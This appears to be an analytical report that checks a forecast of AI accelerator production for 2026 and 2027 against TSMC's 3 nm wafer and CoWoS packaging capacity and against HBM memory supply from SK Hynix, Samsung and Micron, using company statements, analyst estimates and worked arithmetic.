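On 15 October 2026, TSMC left its capital spending plan unchanged and raised its forecast of 2026 revenue growth to 44 percent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* puts capital spending over the first nine months at $40.6 billion. To reach $60 billion, the bottom of its planned range, TSMC would have to spend $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, 40 percent more than in the third (arithmetic).

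That call also gave dates for the new factories, which 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, reports in Chinese translation:

| 3 nm factory (company statements) | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, a further factory announced in October | first half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

TSMC has to finish the wafers for 2027's chips by about late October and start them earlier. Of the four new factories, only the first in Tainan can therefore add much. Arizona might contribute a little, and the other two nothing. Most of the extra 3 nm wafers for the forecast period have to come from converted lines and higher productivity.

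TSMC expects its 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027, but the Nvidia and Google chips assumed here use 3 nm. Extra 2 nm capacity would increase their supply only indirectly, if phone makers moved their newest chips to 2 nm and freed up 3 nm wafers.

TSMC also said in October that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to the Korean news report *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026). But in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026), Wei says the supply gap is still large and that he cannot tell whether it will widen or narrow, because customers keep raising their orders while TSMC adds capacity.

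### The share of TSMC's wafers that the forecast requires

The table compares the forecast's needs with TSMC's output, in millions of wafers. The low case pairs the smallest need with the largest supply, and the high case does the reverse. All the figures are calculated and include the 10 percent for the production lag.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, 3 nm only | 0.11 of 2.3 = 5% | 0.19 of 1.84 = 10% | 0.38 of 1.6 = 24% |
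| 2026, 3 nm and 5 nm | 0.60 of 4.9 = 12% | 0.63 of 4.5 = 14% | 0.94 of 3.9 = 24% |
| 2027, 3 nm only | 0.58 of 2.9 = 20% | 0.94 of 2.3 = 41% | 1.41 of 1.73 = 81% |
| 2027, 3 nm and 5 nm | 0.58 of 6.1 = 10% | 0.94 of 5.6 = 17% | 1.83 of 4.2 = 43% |

For 2027, the low case uses the 8-bit count, with 5.1 million TPUs and Rubins for the rest. The central case uses Dean's 25 million dies and puts them all on 3 nm, because his density requires almost all the chips to be Rubins. The high case uses the 16-bit count and adds 27 percent for the processors and network chips that accompany each accelerator. Its 3 nm figure is based on Rubins alone, and its combined total on an even split between Rubin and B300. It also assumes that 3 nm output grows only 8 percent from 2026 to 2027, about the top of the mid-to-high single-digit growth that TSMC gives for its total capacity historically.

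For 2026, the low case for the 3 nm need includes only TPUs. The central case is the 31 percent of chip area that Dean's density implies for Rubin, and the high case includes TPUs, Rubin and the accompanying chips. For the combined need, the low case uses Dean's chip area, the central case uses the mix of TPUs and B300s, and the high case uses only B300s and accompanying chips.

Supply covers the need in every case, including the high case for 2027. The central share is 41 percent. Dean's 40 percent is not directly comparable because it is a share of 5 nm and 3 nm output combined. Measured his way, the central share is 17 percent, slightly below the 20 percent that his dies would take if capacity grew 15 percent a year.

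### Do wafers limit AI chips before 2028?

Dean expects that wafer supply will not slow the growth of AI chips before 2028, which is a stronger claim than that the wafers exist. What happened in 2026 goes against this expectation.

In March 2026, SemiAnalysis forecast that AI would take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output that year and 86 percent in 2027, counting accelerators, the processors that run alongside them and networking chips. In its forecast, phones and ordinary processors take most of the rest in 2026, leaving no spare capacity, and AI displaces them almost entirely by 2027, even though TSMC adds lines. SemiAnalysis expected 3 nm lines to run above 100 percent of their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, with TSMC moving some processing steps to other factories, The Decoder reports. *The GPU Tsunami*, from the consultancy Creative Strategies, similarly puts demand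 for leading-edge wafers at roughly 110 to 120 percent of available capacity.

These estimates are consistent with the table because AI companies are trying to buy far more silicon than the forecast requires. In the central supply case, 86 percent of 3 nm output in 2027 is about 2 million wafers. The forecast's chips, and the processors and network chips that accompany them, would need about 1.2 million. If AI buyers did get 86 percent, they would have enough wafers to make Rubins equal to about 84 million H100e on the stricter 16-bit count. In the low supply case the total would be 63 million, or 53 million if the die yield were 50 percent instead of 60 (arithmetic). A wafer shortage can therefore limit how much AI companies buy without preventing the forecast from being met.

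People often respond to the shortage argument by saying that AI companies can outbid phone and PC makers, and some evidence supports this. SemiAnalysis says memory prices have weakened demand for phones, which frees wafers for accelerators. TSMC also describes price-sensitive consumer markets as under pressure. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, phones fell from 22 to 21 percent of TSMC's revenue, while high-performance computing, which includes AI, rose from 66 to 68 percent. But phone revenue still grew 10 percent in the third quarter, so phone makers had not yet given up much capacity.

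SemiAnalysis estimates that moving a quarter of phone makers' 3 nm wafers to AI would allow about 700,000 more Rubins. That is 2.8 million H100e when counted at 16-bit precision and 6.2 million at 8-bit, or 5 to 10 percent of the 60 million in the forecast.

The word "outbid" is also a problem because TSMC does not simply sell wafers to whoever pays most. Wei told investors in July that he would not suddenly multiply prices by four or five, because customers could not survive it: "I don't want to squeeze them out from the market." He described allocating wafers among customers to balance the different kinds of processor. A large order placed early may count for more than a high price. According to the outline of a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, Nvidia secured its TSMC allocation early and Google is getting squeezed. Once AI takes 86 percent of the output, only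 about 320,000 wafers are left to bid for, and AI companies can grow further only as fast as TSMC adds capacity.

TSMC's statements should be discounted somewhat, because telling customers that supply is short helps it in negotiations. Customers also have reasons to exaggerate what they need. Wei said that he believes each of them, but "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." TSMC says that it allows for this by checking the construction of data centres, their racks and their power supply, and that a shortage remains. Its spending is stronger evidence, since empty factories would be very expensive. Bloomberg's average of analysts' forecasts for its 2027 spending is $75 billion, and UBS forecasts $90 billion, according to 张.

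Dean was probably right that TSMC can make enough wafers for 60 million H100e in 2027 and wrong that wafers would not be scarce before 2028. His estimate treated all leading-edge wafers as interchangeable, but Nvidia, Google and Amazon moved to 3 nm at about the same time, and phones and server processors were already using it. Packaging is also a constraint. In July, Wei said it was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth.

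### Signs that the calculation has gone wrong

Comparing demand for 3 nm wafers with combined 3 nm and 5 nm capacity makes supply look less tight than it is. In the central case for 2027, demand is 41 percent of 3 nm capacity but 17 percent of the combined total. TSMC can convert 5 nm lines to 3 nm, but those lines then stop producing 5 nm wafers, so adding them to 3 nm capacity without subtracting them from 5 nm capacity counts them twice.

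In 2025, the four big designers used about 383,000 wafers, or 11 percent of TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm output. The low case for 2027 gives 10 percent, which would mean that AI's share had fallen during a boom. That makes the low case a poor estimate of what AI companies will use, though it is a sound minimum for what the forecast requires on the 8-bit count.

The assumed wafer price can distort the supply estimate. If extending the revenue method shows output jumping in a quarter when no factory opened, the price assumption is the first thing to change. SemiAnalysis's quarterly counts for 2025 were 4 to 12 percent below the revenue-based figures, and Epoch AI suggests that its fixed price may be the reason. Assuming $25,000 per wafer would not raise the central share for 2027, because the central supply estimate already matches that price.

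The biggest doubt about this estimate is the number of Rubins per wafer. SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the 3 nm wafers used for phones would make 700,000 Rubins. If phones take half of the 3 nm output that AI leaves over in 2026, a quarter of their wafers is about 92,000, which would make 1.4 million Rubins at the yields assumed here, or twice as many. SemiAnalysis may be counting only part of a year, or assuming that phones use fewer wafers. But if a wafer supplies half as many Rubins as assumed here, the central estimate of wafers needed in 2027 doubles to about 80 percent of 3 nm output, and the high estimate is more than TSMC can make.

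SemiAnalysis's share for 2026 supports the same conclusion. Just under 60 percent of 1.84 million wafers is about 1.1 million, more than the forecast's chips would need that year on both processes combined. Actual output is running ahead of the forecast, and the total also includes host processors, network chips and wafers for early 2027, but these may not explain all of the difference. Comparing Nvidia's Rubin shipments for early 2027 with TSMC's 3 nm revenue from the previous quarter would give the first direct test of the assumed number of chips per wafer.

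## Advanced packaging needed and TSMC's CoWoS plans

TSMC can probably make enough leading-edge wafers for Dean's forecast, but TSMC or another company must then package the dies with memory to make accelerators. With the yields used earlier, a thousand H100s need 37 CoWoS wafers, a thousand B300s 74 and a thousand Rubins 104 (arithmetic). A Rubin uses 2.8 times as much of a CoWoS wafer as an H100, but on the 16-bit count a quarter as many Rubins provide the same computing power, so they need 29 percent less packaging in total, or 68 percent less on the 8-bit count.

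### CoWoS wafers for the forecast

The table converts 25 million H100e for 2026 and 60 million for 2027 into packages and CoWoS wafers. The wafer figures include the correction of 1.15 from the check against Nvidia's 2024 and 2025 chips. "Half" means half of the H100e.

| Mix of chips (arithmetic) | Accelerators | CoWoS wafers |
|---|---|---|
| 2026: all B300 | 10.0 million | 846,000 |
| 2026: 3.3 million TPUs, the rest B300 | 10.3 million | 819,000 |
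| 2026: the same TPUs, 1.56 million Trainium2, the rest B300 | 11.4 million | 850,000 |
| 2027: all Rubin, 16-bit count | 15.0 million | 1.80 million |
| 2027: half Rubin, half B300, 16-bit count | 19.5 million | 1.91 million |
| 2027: half Rubin, half B300, 8-bit count | 15.4 million | 1.42 million |
| 2027: 5.1 million TPUs, the rest Rubin, 8-bit count | 10.6 million | 1.01 million |

The Trainium2 figure extends Epoch AI's estimate of 390,000 chips for the first quarter of 2026 to the whole year. The choice of mix hardly matters in 2026, when the three results are within 4 percent of each other, but in 2027 the largest result is almost twice the smallest. Google's share also matters on the 8-bit count, because TPUs need more than twice as much packaging per H100e as Rubins do.

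### TSMC's statements and the analysts' figures

TSMC publishes growth rates and spending for its packaging, but not wafers per month. It has said that CoWoS capacity will grow by more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027. In July 2026, TSMC assigned 10 to 20 percent of that year's capital budget, or between $6 billion and $12.8 billion, to packaging, testing, mask making and other items. When an analyst asked how much was for packaging alone, Wei gave no figure and said that TSMC moves money to wherever the bottleneck is, which had lately included testing machines.

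Wei also told investors that he welcomed a competing packaging method from Intel because it would reduce the load on TSMC. A supplier with idle lines would have little reason to welcome a competitor, so this is better evidence of a shortage than the usual assurances about strong demand.

Estimates of monthly capacity from analysts and the trade press rose during 2026. Epoch AI used 90,000 to 110,000 wafers per month for the end of the year. In July, Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) cited a report by the Taiwanese trade publisher DIGITIMES that TSMC had planned for 110,000 but would pass 130,000. In September, AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) repeated the 130,000 figure, crediting another Taiwanese outlet, TechNews. UDN's *AI 加速器需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預期* reports that an unnamed brokerage expects 140,000.

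Estimates for 2027 are further apart:

- 180,000 wafers per month at the end of the year, which the brokerage raised from 170,000, according to UDN's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估*.
- At least 200,000, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, the DIGITIMES article behind the Eastmoney report.
- 227,000, a target in industry estimates that the research firm TrendForce cited and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relays.
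- 240,000 to 260,000 at the end of the year, which Eastmoney describes as the market's optimistic view.

The highest of these looks doubtful. AsiaAI.FYI expects TSMC to reach 260,000 only in 2028, and the brokerage expects 220,000 at the end of 2028. The calculations below use 200,000 as the central figure for the end of 2027, with 180,000 and 250,000 as the low and high cases.

Equipment lead times limit how much TSMC can still change its packaging capacity for 2027. Chen reports that lead times are at least seven to nine months and that TSMC had not yet divided its orders among suppliers in July 2026. Packaging for chips sold in 2027 has to start by early November 2027, so a machine ordered after about March would arrive too late to help. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC has been ordering equipment at existing prices instead of bargaining, apparently because it cares more about on-time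 delivery than lower prices.

New sites will not help much by then either. TSMC plans to build packaging plants as part of its Arizona expansion, but Wei gave no firm schedule. For now, all of its packaging capacity is in Taiwan, and wafers made in Arizona are flown there, according to TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS*.

### From year-end capacity to a year's output

TSMC had capacity for about 70,000 CoWoS wafers per month at the end of 2025. If that rises steadily to 130,000 at the end of 2026, capacity will average 100,000 wafers per month over the year, or 1.2 million wafers in total.

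Chips sold in 2026 were packaged about eight weeks earlier, between early November 2025 and early November 2026. Capacity averaged about 67,000 wafers per month in the last two months of 2025. From January to October 2026, it rose from 70,000 to 120,000 and averaged 95,000. The total for the twelve months is 1.08 million wafers, 10 percent less than the calendar-year total.

Some of these wafers go to chips other than accelerators. The four big US designers used about 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS supply in 2025. Server processors are also moving to this kind of packaging. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* reports an estimate that Venice, AMD's next server processor, will need about 270,000 wafers in 2027, up from 50,000 in 2026. That would be about 15 percent of TSMC's CoWoS output for 2027, so the table uses an assumed accelerator share of 85 percent for both years.

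| CoWoS supply (arithmetic from outside estimates) | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per month, end of 2026 | 100,000 | 130,000 | 140,000 |
| Wafers for chips sold in 2026 | 0.96 million | 1.08 million | 1.13 million |
| Of these, for accelerators | 0.82 million | 0.92 million | 0.96 million |
| Wafers per month, end of 2027 | 180,000 | 200,000 | 250,000 |
| Wafers for chips sold in 2027 | 1.76 million | 1.84 million | 2.05 million |
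| Of these, for accelerators | 1.49 million | 1.57 million | 1.74 million |

All three cases for 2027 start from 130,000 wafers per month. The high case ends the year with 39 percent more capacity than the low case but provides only 17 percent more wafers for chips sold in 2027, because most of the extra lines open late in the year. Analysts' disagreement about year-end capacity therefore matters less for the 2027 chip supply than it seems to.

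### Monthly and yearly figures

Some pages mislabel yearly CoWoS totals as monthly capacity, which makes supply look twelve times larger than it is. One investor page lists 675,000, 1.275 million and 2.31 million wafers per month, which look like yearly totals for 2025, 2026 and 2027. Dividing them by twelve gives plausible averages of about 56,000, 106,000 and 193,000 wafers per month. Nvidia used about 377,000 CoWoS wafers in all of 2025, so any figure of several hundred thousand per month for these years is almost certainly a yearly total.

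The same check helps with figures that have no clear date. Tom's Hardware gives TSMC's capacity as over 106,000 wafers per month in 2026 and 227,000 in 2027. The 106,000 matches the yearly average from the investor page, so it is probably an average too. The 227,000 is more likely the level TSMC reaches late in the year, because as an average it would mean 2.7 million wafers for the year, well above the other estimates.

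Alderson's *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?* reproduces Morgan Stanley's estimates for each customer, with Nvidia at 200 in 2024, 425 in 2025 and 595 in 2026. The units appear to be thousands of wafers per year, since the first two figures would then be close to Epoch AI's estimates. Nvidia's share for 2026 is 60 percent, so the total for all customers would be about 990,000 wafers, close to the low case above. Later estimates are higher. Digital Citizen cites a forecast that Nvidia will need about 1.2 million wafers in 2027, 57 percent more than in 2026, which implies about 760,000 for 2026.

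### Testing the forecast's allowance for difficulty

Under Dean's assumptions, raw packaging capacity grows eightfold from 2024 to 2027, but manufacturing difficulty reduces that growth by a factor of about 1.7, leaving capacity for 4.6 times as many H100-sized dies.

Raw output has grown less than he assumed. If capacity grew steadily between the year-end estimates, TSMC processed about 312,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024 and 645,000 in 2025, and would process 1.2 million in 2026 and 1.98 million in 2027. Output would then grow by a factor of 6.3 over three years, or between 6.0 and 7.3 in the low and high cases for the end of 2027. TSMC's stated growth rate of more than 80 percent a year compounds to a factor of at least 5.8 over three years, which is consistent with the analysts' figures.

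Dean's forecast counts H100-sized dies, and each Rubin package has two of them, so counting packages per wafer overstates the loss from harder packaging. Packages per wafer fall from 28 for the H100 to 12 for Rubin, a factor of 2.3, compared with Dean's 1.7.

| Accelerator (arithmetic) | Packages per wafer | Packaging yield | H100-sized dies per wafer, after losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 28 | 97% | 27 |
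| B300 | 17 | 80% | 27 |
| Rubin | 12 | 80% | 19 |

The change from the H100 to the B300 therefore did not reduce the number of dies per wafer, and the change to Rubin reduces it by a factor of 1.4. Dividing 6.3 by 1.4 gives growth of about 4.5 times in packaged dies from 2024 to 2027, the same as the growth in chip area in Dean's production table. He overestimated both the growth in capacity and the loss to difficulty, and the two errors nearly cancel.

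They do not cancel in every year, because Dean spread the packaging difficulty evenly across the years, while most of it arrives with Rubin. In 2026, raw output is about 3.8 times the 2024 level and dies per wafer have not yet fallen, so TSMC can package roughly 21 million dies, compared with Dean's 16 million. That fits the higher silicon use inferred from the sales data.

Larger packages could still make Dean's allowance look right. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*, TSMC is mass-producing packages 5.5 times the area of a reticle (858 mm²) and plans sizes of 9.5 reticles in 2027 and 14 in 2028. By area alone, a wafer fits at most eight 9.5-reticle packages or five 14-reticle packages. Nvidia's announced four-die Rubin Ultra was to use the 9.5-reticle size. At five packages per wafer and 80 percent yield, it would have supplied 16 dies per wafer, a loss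 by a factor of 1.7 compared with the H100, the same as Dean's total. The reported switch to a two-die design avoids most of that loss in 2027.

### Packaging outside TSMC

DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts that 26 million high-end cloud accelerators will ship in 2027 and that TSMC will package 85.8 percent of them. That leaves about 3.7 million for other companies to package.

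The largest alternative suppliers are the Taiwanese contractor ASE, with its subsidiary SPIL, and the American contractor Amkor. UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*, which reports more of the same DIGITIMES research, puts demand for CoWoS-like packaging at these companies at 466,000 wafers in 2027, 5.5 times the 2026 figure. By the end of 2027, ASE should have capacity for 45,000 wafers per month and Amkor for 20,000.

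Adding those 466,000 wafers to TSMC's supply would be a mistake. DIGITIMES attributes the increase to two server processors, AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera, whose packaging TSMC will share with the contractors. ASE and Amkor free up capacity for accelerators mainly by taking processors off TSMC's lines. The central case above already reserves 15 percent of TSMC's output, or 0.28 million wafers, for products other than accelerators, so the contractors can free up at most that much. It makes sense either to raise the accelerators' share of TSMC's lines or to add the contractors' processor packaging as new supply, but not both.

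Intel's EMIB method connects dies through small silicon bridges embedded in the substrate, so it needs no full interposer. Taiwanese analysts cited by TecnoAndroid estimate that the newer version, EMIB-T, will have capacity equal to 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers per month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. At the top of the 2027 range, ten months of production would add 0.2 million wafers. The actual contribution is probably smaller, since DIGITIMES expects Google to adopt EMIB-T only in the first half of 2028, with its TPU v9, although Amazon should start using an older version for some Trainium3 chips in the first half of 2027.

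DIGITIMES' count suggests a similar upper limit. If the 3.7 million accelerators packaged outside TSMC were about the size of a TPU v7, they would need 0.22 million CoWoS wafers. Some may be Chinese chips, and Intel's capacity already covers those on EMIB, so this figure is a check on the 0.2 million, not an addition to it.

Together, the contractors and Intel could add between zero and about 0.48 million wafers to the 1.57 million that accelerators get in the central case for 2027. A deal between TSMC and GlobalFoundries for American-made interposers adds nothing that year, because production will increase only in the first half of 2028, according to Tom's Hardware, and the interposers still need packaging lines.

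### How many H100e the packaging allows

The table shows how much output TSMC's packaging could support, excluding outside supply. The low case uses the smallest supply and a correction of 1.22, and the high case uses the largest supply and a correction of 1.07.

| Million H100e (arithmetic) | Forecast | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026: 3.3 million TPUs, the rest B300 | 25 | 24 | 28 | 31 |
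| 2027: half Rubin, half B300, 16-bit count | 60 | 44 | 49 | 59 |
| 2027: all Rubin, 16-bit count | 60 | 47 | 52 | 63 |
| 2027: half Rubin, half B300, 8-bit count | 60 | 59 | 66 | 79 |
| 2027: 5.1 million TPUs, the rest Rubin, 8-bit count | 60 | 89 | 101 | 123 |

Packaging capacity in 2026 is enough for 24 to 31 million H100e, so the forecast of 25 million is probably within reach. The central estimate of 28 million is close to the 29 million implied by the sales trend. AI companies therefore seem to be using nearly all the packaging available to them, as Wei's remarks in July imply.

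For 2027, the range is 44 to 63 million H100e on the 16-bit count and 59 to 123 million on the 8-bit count. If all the chips are Rubins, the central 16-bit figure is 13 percent below the forecast, mainly because Rubin's density on 16-bit numbers is below Dean's average. TSMC could package about 26 million H100-sized dies, slightly more than Dean's 25 million.

Outside suppliers could close the gap. Reaching 60 million H100e on the 16-bit count would take about 0.23 million more wafers, roughly half the maximum that the contractors and Intel could contribute. A higher yield would also be enough. The table uses an 80 percent yield for Rubin, while TSMC claims over 98 percent for its 5.5-reticle packages, according to Tom's Hardware. At 98 percent, the central figure for an all-Rubin year rises from 52 to 64 million H100e. TSMC's figure may not apply to Rubin, whose yield neither TSMC nor Nvidia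 publishes.

Testing, however, could limit finished output even if TSMC meets its packaging targets, and estimates of CoWoS wafers per month do not capture this limit. Tom's Hardware reports that Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper and that Rubin could take up to seven times as long. Wei confirmed that testing machines were scarce.

The DIGITIMES forecast offers a check that does not depend on the assumed packages per wafer. The 26 million accelerators would need to average 2.3 H100e each to supply 60 million H100e. A TPU v7 has that rating, and a B300's is slightly higher. The average is plausible if small chips such as Trainium2, at 0.66 H100e, do not make up too much of the total. But DIGITIMES also estimates that customers will want 2.165 million CoWoS wafers from TSMC in 2027. To process them all in 2027, TSMC would have to end the year with capacity for about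 230,000 wafers per month, which is near the 227,000 target but above the central case.

Packaging is a tighter limit than silicon on Dean's forecast. In the central cases for 2027, the forecast requires 41 percent of TSMC's 3 nm wafers and about 115 percent of the CoWoS wafers available for accelerators on the 16-bit count. SemiAnalysis argued in March 2026 that the industry's shortage had shifted from CoWoS to silicon, which may describe what AI companies were trying to buy that spring.

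## Memory stacks needed and the plans of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron

Memory, the third input, was in the shortest supply of the three during 2025. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron tell investors much about prices, spending and contracts but do not publish how many HBM stacks they make, so outsiders have to infer the supply from revenue, chip sales and when new plants open.

### Stacks and gigabytes for 2026 and 2027

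The table uses the same product mixes as the packaging calculation. At a packaging yield of 80 percent, a finished B300 or Rubin uses up ten stacks and 360 GB. A TPU v7 uses up about 8.2 stacks and 198 GB. The totals include the 1.15 correction from the check against shipped chips.

| Mix of chips (all arithmetic) | HBM stacks, million | HBM, billion GB |
|---|---|---|
| 2026: all B300 | 115 | 4.1 |
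| 2026: 3.3 million TPUs, the rest B300 | 111 | 3.6 |
| 2026: the same TPUs, 1.56 million Trainium2, the rest B300 | 114 | 3.6 |
| 2027: all Rubin, 16-bit count | 173 | 6.2 |
| 2027: half Rubin, half B300, 16-bit count | 224 | 8.1 |
| 2027: half Rubin, half B300, 8-bit count | 177 | 6.4 |
| 2027: 5.1 million TPUs, the rest Rubin, 8-bit count | 111 | 3.4 |

A slow changeover to Rubin increases the need for memory far more than the need for packaging. On the 16-bit count, supplying half the H100e with B300s requires 6 percent more CoWoS wafers and 30 percent more memory, because the slower B300 carries as much memory as Rubin.

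Nvidia's 2027 mix will probably fall between the all-Rubin and half-and-half rows. TrendForce expects racks built on the B300 to lead Nvidia's shipments in 2026 and sell well through the first half of 2027 (DRAMeXchange, 2026). It expects Rubin racks to take over after that and make up the largest share of 2027 shipments.

The row with TPUs is probably too low, because it assumes every TPU has the v7's 192 GB. Counterpoint Research's *HBM Demand for AI Server Compute ASICs to Grow 35x by 2028* describes Google's HBM needs growing massively as new TPU generations ship.

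### From stacks to DRAM wafers

Memory makers expand by adding DRAM wafer capacity, so comparing the stacks needed with their plants requires converting stacks to wafers. The table shows this conversion for three stack heights.

| Step (arithmetic) | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM dies that fit on a wafer | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Dies that pass testing, at 85% | 425 | 425 | 425 |
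| Stacks those dies could fill | 53 | 35 | 27 |
| Share of stacks that work, at 98% per layer | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| Working stacks per wafer | 45 | 28 | 19 |
| GB per stack, at 3 GB per layer | 24 | 36 | 48 |
| GB per wafer | 1,085 | 1,000 | 920 |

The count of 500 dies assumes that each DRAM die fills the stack's whole 11 by 11 mm footprint. Both yields are assumptions because the makers keep the real ones secret. Taller stacks fail more often because every layer must succeed. If each added layer succeeds 98 percent of the time, a 12-layer stack succeeds 0.98¹² ≈ 78 percent of the time.

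With 12-layer stacks, a billion gigabytes of HBM takes about a million DRAM wafers. Meeting the 2026 forecast with TPUs and B300s would take about 3.6 million wafers, or 300,000 a month. Meeting the 2027 forecast with only Rubin chips would take 6.2 million, or about 520,000 a month. A wafer yields 885 GB if the success rate per layer is 97 percent and 1,130 GB if it is 99 percent, so the wafer counts are uncertain by at least 13 percent in either direction.

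Going from 8 to 12 layers reduces the stacks per wafer by 38 percent but the gigabytes per wafer by only 8 percent. The supply estimates below start from gigabytes because a supplier's stack output can fall while its memory output hardly changes. DRAM makers quote die capacity in gigabits. A 24-gigabit die holds 3 GB, and confusing the two units changes the answer by a factor of eight.

### Estimating output from revenue

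The other way to estimate how many gigabytes of HBM are sold is to divide HBM revenue by the price per gigabyte. This avoids guessing yields, and revenue figures are easier to find than wafer counts. Micron has put the world HBM market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Epoch AI cites a similar Goldman Sachs estimate of $36 billion for 2025.

Epoch AI splits those totals into quarters by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by its estimated market share. SK Hynix, for example, disclosed that HBM made up about 30 percent of its DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2024 and 40 percent in the fourth. The estimated quarterly market grows from $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $7.5 billion in the fourth, dips to $6.5 billion in early 2025 and reaches $11.2 billion at the end of that year. Epoch AI is more confident in the annual totals than in any single quarter.

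The price is the weak part. The range used earlier was $10 to $20 per gigabyte, and three estimates fall inside it (all arithmetic from outside estimates):

- Epoch AI's figure of $2,900 for the 192 GB in a B200 comes to $15 per gigabyte.
- Epoch AI puts Samsung's shipment of 7 million stacks to China in December 2024 at about $1.4 billion, or $200 per stack. If each stack held 16 GB, like the H100's, the price was $12.50 per gigabyte.
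- Nvidia's HBM cost $24.3 billion in 2025. Its sold chips, its unsold and unfinished ones and the stock it bought ahead come to about 1.35 billion GB, which gives $18 per gigabyte.

At $15 per GB, the 2024 HBM market was about 1.2 billion GB. At $18 per GB, the 2025 market was about 1.9 billion GB, equal to 54 million stacks of 36 GB or 81 million of 24 GB. Making that much memory would have taken about 1.9 million DRAM wafers, or 160,000 a month.

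The four big US designers took about 90 percent of the 2025 memory total and sold 12.6 million H100e, which works out to about 139 GB for each H100e sold. The formulas give 82 GB per H100e for the H100 and 144 GB for the B300. The 2025 figure is near the top of that range partly because it includes memory in chips that Nvidia had not yet sold. This check against chip sales is not fully independent, since the $18 price comes from the same Epoch AI data, but it would have exposed an error of a factor of two.

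Estimating output from revenue is unreliable when prices change, as they did in 2026. In the third quarter, SK Hynix's revenue rose 32 percent on the previous quarter, while its DRAM shipments rose only about 10 percent, according to the call transcript in 董 (2026), *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. Its average DRAM price rose by a high-20s percentage for the second quarter in a row. Revenue was 4.3 times as high as a year earlier, so dividing it by the 2025 price would suggest that output had more than quadrupled.

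HBM prices move less abruptly because suppliers agree them about a year ahead, but they are rising too. In December 2025, Micron forecast that the HBM market would grow by about 40 percent a year, from $35 billion in 2025 to around $100 billion in 2028, which implies $49 billion in 2026 and $69 billion in 2027. At $18 per gigabyte, $69 billion buys 3.8 billion GB, but if the price rises 30 percent, it buys only 2.9 billion GB. Micron made the forecast before most of the 2026 price increases, so actual revenue may well be higher even if suppliers ship no more memory.

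### SK Hynix

SK Hynix is the largest of the three suppliers. Dean put its share of the HBM market at about 60 percent in early 2025. The brokerage Nomura now puts it at almost half, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026).

In its third-quarter results, released at the end of October 2026, SK Hynix (2026) said that it would run its M15X plant at maximum capacity by the end of the year to make more HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses. It expected HBM4 to overtake the previous generation, HBM3E, in volume and revenue in the fourth quarter. The first phase of its Yongin site will enter full-scale operation in 2027. The company gave no spending total but said that investment would rise significantly in 2027, with the scale and timing adjusted to customer demand.

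Of these plans, M15X matters most for the forecast. Memory has to be ready eight weeks before the chip is sold, so the memory for 2027's chips has to be ready between about early November 2026 and early November 2027. M15X can contribute for almost all of that period if it is full by December 2026. Yongin can contribute only what its lines finish before November 2027, and processing, stacking and testing take several months.

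On the call, SK Hynix said its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). This includes volumes still under negotiation as well as signed contracts. The company has signed long-term agreements with 14 customers, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. SK Hynix also said customers wanted more than twice the HBM it could supply and that demand would exceed supply through 2030.

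None of these statements includes a figure for HBM output. A supplier can sell out without producing much, and memory customers have the same reasons as TSMC's customers to overstate their needs. The contracts and the M15X date are firmer evidence than the estimate of demand. The closest SK Hynix comes to a volume forecast is that its total DRAM shipments, measured in bits, will rise by a mid-20s percentage in the fourth quarter of 2026.

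董 reports that Nvidia has replaced some 12-layer HBM4 stacks with 8-layer ones. On the call, SK Hynix's managers confirmed the general pattern without naming the customer. They said customers use shorter stacks because HBM is scarce and they can build more accelerators from the same total memory. They added that moving from 12-layer HBM4 to 8-layer HBM4E would reduce memory per stack by much less than a third because each HBM4E layer holds more. With 4 GB layers, for example, a stack would go from 36 GB to 32 GB (arithmetic). Shorter stacks need more base dies and more final assembly work per gigabyte, so a shortage could move to those steps.

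### Samsung

Samsung was late with earlier generations of HBM, and in early 2025 Dean still described it as catching up. Its HBM4 is now in volume production. *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (권, 2026) reports from the call of 29 October that Samsung's HBM4 revenue more than tripled from the previous quarter in the third quarter of 2026 and made up 60 percent of its HBM revenue. Samsung aimed to hold as large a share of the HBM market as of the DRAM market in the second half of the year, and believes it has already done so.

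It has sold its entire 2027 HBM supply at its target prices and says major customers keep asking for more. It plans to start mass production of HBM4E in the first half of 2027 and raise output in the second half. As with Yongin, only part of that increase can reach chips sold by December.

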